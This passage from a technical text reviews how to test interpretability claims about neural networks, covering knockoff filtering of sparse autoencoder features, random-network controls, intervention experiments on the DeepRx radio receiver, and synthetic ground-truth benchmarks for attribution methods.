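A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, and a developer may accept a few false results to find more real ones. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false results among those reported. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls this rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as its original, but carries no information about the target beyond what the real features provide.

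A single model then predicts the target from the real features and the knockoffs together. If it gives feature *j* the weight βⱼ and its knockoff the weight β̃ⱼ, the feature's score is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

For an irrelevant feature, the score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method chooses the lowest threshold *t* for which

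(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ q

where *q* is the permitted false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to a layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The study tested the 512 most active of an autoencoder's 32,768 features and selected 129 at a false discovery rate of 10%. The formula implies that at most 11 features had scores at or below the negative of the threshold.

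The results don't justify the paper's conclusion that the remaining 75% of the tested features are noise or spurious correlations, because two duplicate features can split the weight between them so that neither passes. Irrelevant features produce strongly negative scores by chance, yet the paper interprets such scores as signs of misleading features.

The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features. The knockoffs come from a bell-shaped distribution, but sparse features are often exactly zero, and one of the selected features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A developer can check the method by shuffling the labels and rerunning it several times. Shuffling removes any real connection between the features and the labels, so the method should select nothing in at least 90% of runs.

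To use knockoffs with DeepRx, a developer could replace the positive and negative labels with a condition such as "delay spread above 200 nanoseconds". The method would then select features that add information about delay spread beyond what the other features contain.

### New inputs, and a network that has learned nothing

A search that keeps the best of many rules favors those that scored well partly by chance, so a rule's precision is too high on the inputs used to find it. In an earlier example, about 25 rules reached a precision of 1 by chance, and their precision would fall to about 0.1 on new inputs. A simulator can easily generate new inputs for testing a rule, and some should use radio channel models that were not used in the search. The developer should also look for inputs that fit the description but lie outside the group, as the sensitivity tests for sparse features do.

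Even a description that holds on new inputs may have nothing to do with training. The control is to run the same procedure on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders for language models and found that several common scores did not always clearly separate trained networks from random ones. One reason may be that a random network still performs some computation and can preserve or amplify structure already in its inputs.

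Even an untrained DeepRx could easily arrange its activations by SNR. Suppose the simulator keeps the signal power at 1 and changes only the noise. The received power is then 11 at an SNR of −10 dB and 1.003 at 25 dB, so an untrained layer whose activations grew with the size of its inputs would order noisy signals by SNR. Tuononen and colleagues call SNR a key learned factor, but they report no comparison with an untrained receiver. The band of activations ordered by SNR is therefore good evidence that the layer represents SNR, but weaker evidence that this resulted from training.

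A developer could create several untrained receivers and compare the SNRs of neighbouring inputs in each. If neighbours differed by 2 dB in the trained receiver and 6 dB in the untrained ones, training would have made the ordering much sharper. If they differed by 2 dB in both, "ordered by SNR" would still describe the layer accurately and might be useful for monitoring, but it would not explain how the receiver works.

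To test explanations of single inputs, Löffler and colleagues use a more gradual version of the control. They randomise a network one layer at a time, starting at the output, and measure how much the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same does not depend on what the network learned. They use this method as only one of six tests because other researchers had shown that its result depends on the data. For an explanation of a layer such as B1-PRE, a developer has to start at the input or at the layer itself, because randomising later layers cannot change the activations in B1-PRE.

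The explanation method can itself contain learned parts, which need a separate control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained autoencoders on real activations but constrained either the feature directions or the features' activation patterns to random values. The table compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders.

| Test | Random baselines | Fully trained |
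|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the network's output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences are so small that a good score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses. If somebody reports that 80% of DeepRx's features have a matching simulator setting, we would first need to know what percentage of a partly random autoencoder's features also have one.

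### Changing the conditions, then the units

When descriptors are correlated, as SNR and delay spread may be in recordings from a real network, a simulator can separate them by changing one condition and holding the rest constant.

The invented one-page report described a group of clean signals with a delay spread above 240 nanoseconds and pilots in one time step. About 70% of the inputs that satisfied its rule belonged to the group, compared with 0.3% of those that didn't. A developer could simulate 1,000 new inputs that satisfy the rule and expect about 700 to belong to the group. The developer would then simulate the same inputs again, with the same bits and random numbers for the noise, but with a delay spread of 150 nanoseconds. If the description is right, only a few should still belong to the group, while about 700 should if the developer changes the user speed instead. The developer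 should write down these predictions before running the simulations, since almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards.

Because DeepRx's simulator draws these settings independently, the original data amount to a randomised experiment. If the activations vary with delay spread and the connection passes the tests for chance, no other simulator setting can explain it. Simulating the same input twice also removes the variation caused by random bits and noise, so it could reveal a small effect of delay spread that the probes missed. It is needed for descriptors that software calculates from the signal, since nobody assigned those at random.

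These experiments show what changes the units' activations. To find out whether the activations affect the output, a developer has to change them directly. Setting them to zero may produce a combination that never occurs in practice, so it is safer to copy the activations from another real input.

In theory, a log-likelihood ratio is roughly inversely proportional to the noise power for a given received value and radio channel. To test a description involving SNR, a developer could simulate an input twice, the second time with 3 dB more noise, and copy the activations of the units that reveal the most about SNR from the noisier version into the cleaner one. If later layers use these units to estimate the noise, the ratios should shrink towards zero by up to half, and few should change sign. This would lower the receiver's confidence in the bits without causing many more errors. Many sign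 changes would suggest that the copying had damaged the signal itself.

The developer should make changes of the same size to randomly chosen units as a comparison, because the editing scores in the table above show that partly random features changed the output as successfully as trained ones. If changing the units in B1-PRE has no effect, they may still normally contribute to the output. DeepRx consists of blocks with shortcut connections, which carry a block's input past its inner layers, and information about noise could reach the output by that route.

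### Detecting unfamiliar signals

Tuononen and colleagues tested their groups on the practical task of recognising out-of-distribution inputs. They used HDBSCAN to assign new inputs to the groups they had found in B1-PRE. Good groups should include familiar inputs and exclude unfamiliar ones, which in this test were the signals with a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds.

The original method assigned 15.6% of the unfamiliar inputs to a group, and the refined method assigned only two of them. But the share of familiar inputs assigned to a group also fell, from 91.8% to 79.0%. The researchers interpret this as better handling of uncertainty. An engineer who treats every unclustered input as an alarm would get more than twice as many false alarms. The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs if 1% were unfamiliar.

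| | Original method | Refined method |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs detected, out of 100 | 84 | About 100 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 familiar inputs | 812 | 2,079 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 5% |

The choice of method depends on how serious a missed signal is. Accuracy, averaged equally over familiar and unfamiliar inputs, is 88% for the original method and 89% for the refined version, so the refined method may mostly be stricter. A fair comparison would set both methods to the same rate of false alarms and then count the unfamiliar inputs each detects.

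The result shows that the activations of B1-PRE contain enough information to separate these unfamiliar signals from most familiar ones, and that the refined method preserves this information. Probes, however, could not predict delay spread from the same layer. Many of the delays in the probe experiments were too short for the receiver to resolve, but the layer evidently responds to a delay of 1,000 nanoseconds.

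The test does not show that the groups represent concepts. With both methods, nearly all the clustered training inputs belonged to one group, so the test mainly checked whether a new input fell inside one large region. Measuring the distance to the nearest known inputs might work just as well, without any groups. The test also doesn't depend on the descriptions, so an engineer could replace every description with a false one and get the same alarms. The researchers also note that they tried only one scenario. Very fast users or a new type of interference might produce activations well inside the familiar region.

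Fine-tuning DeepRx with influence functions has the same limit, since it improved the receiver without describing the helpful examples. To test a description, a developer has to use it. If, according to the report, the errors come from clean signals with long delays and one pilot step, the developer can simulate 10,000 more such signals, retrain the receiver on them and measure its errors under those conditions. The developer should compare this receiver with one retrained on 10,000 other inputs with equally high error rates, because any difficult examples may help.

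### Tests with a known answer

These tests all examine one description at a time. To measure how often a method finds the right answer, researchers also test it on artificial data in which they have planted the answer, because nobody knows the right one for a real network.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) is an influential early test of saliency methods, which score the importance of each input value, on time series. The researchers used artificial data partly because people cannot judge an explanation of several parallel series by eye, as they can with an image. Each input had 50 features over 50 time steps. In a known part of this grid, they added a constant for one class and subtracted it for the other. They made 70 such data sets, trained several kinds of network, and checked whether the saliency methods highlighted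 the altered part, using a random ranking as a control.

Most combinations of network and method failed, even though the networks classified more than 95% of inputs correctly. The methods often found the right time step but marked almost every feature at that step as important. For one common type of recurrent network, their results did not clearly differ from those of the random ranking. A two-step method improved the results substantially. It scores the time steps first, then the features within the important steps, and multiplies the two scores.

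They also compared the known answer with a popular test that removes the highlighted values and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest fall had the lowest precision and recall, so an explanation can pass a removal test and still point to the wrong values. Checking against the known answer can also mislead, because a network may need only some of the planted values, and a method that correctly ignores the rest will seem to have missed them.

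Later work has made such tests easier to run and extended them to other tasks. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) hides one pattern in random noise and varies one property at a time, for example by making the pattern cover 20% of the series in one class and 40% in the other. Researchers had been writing their own generators for each study, so *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) offers a software package that generates this kind of data, records where each pattern lies and calculates standard scores.

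*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) builds known causes of future values into artificial series, so it can score explanations of forecasts without removing anything. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) covers images, time series and tables, and uses interventions to define which features are important. To test sparse autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from known features. Three of four leading types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, so an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer fairly well from features that are mostly wrong.

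The time-series benchmarks test whether a method identifies the parts of an input that matter. They do not test whether it can find a group in a layer and describe it correctly, but a developer could build such a test from DeepRx's activations. For example, they could select the inputs with a delay spread above 250 nanoseconds and one pilot step, about 3,450 of the 40,000, and raise the activations of five units for these inputs only. The clustering should then find this group, and the rule search should return the rule used to select it.

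Repeating the test with smaller and smaller changes would show the smallest effect the method can detect. If the method found the planted group only when the activations rose by at least two standard deviations, failing to find a delay-spread group in the real layer would rule out only effects of that size or larger. The developer should also run the method on artificial activations that vary smoothly with SNR and contain no groups, and count how many groups it reports.
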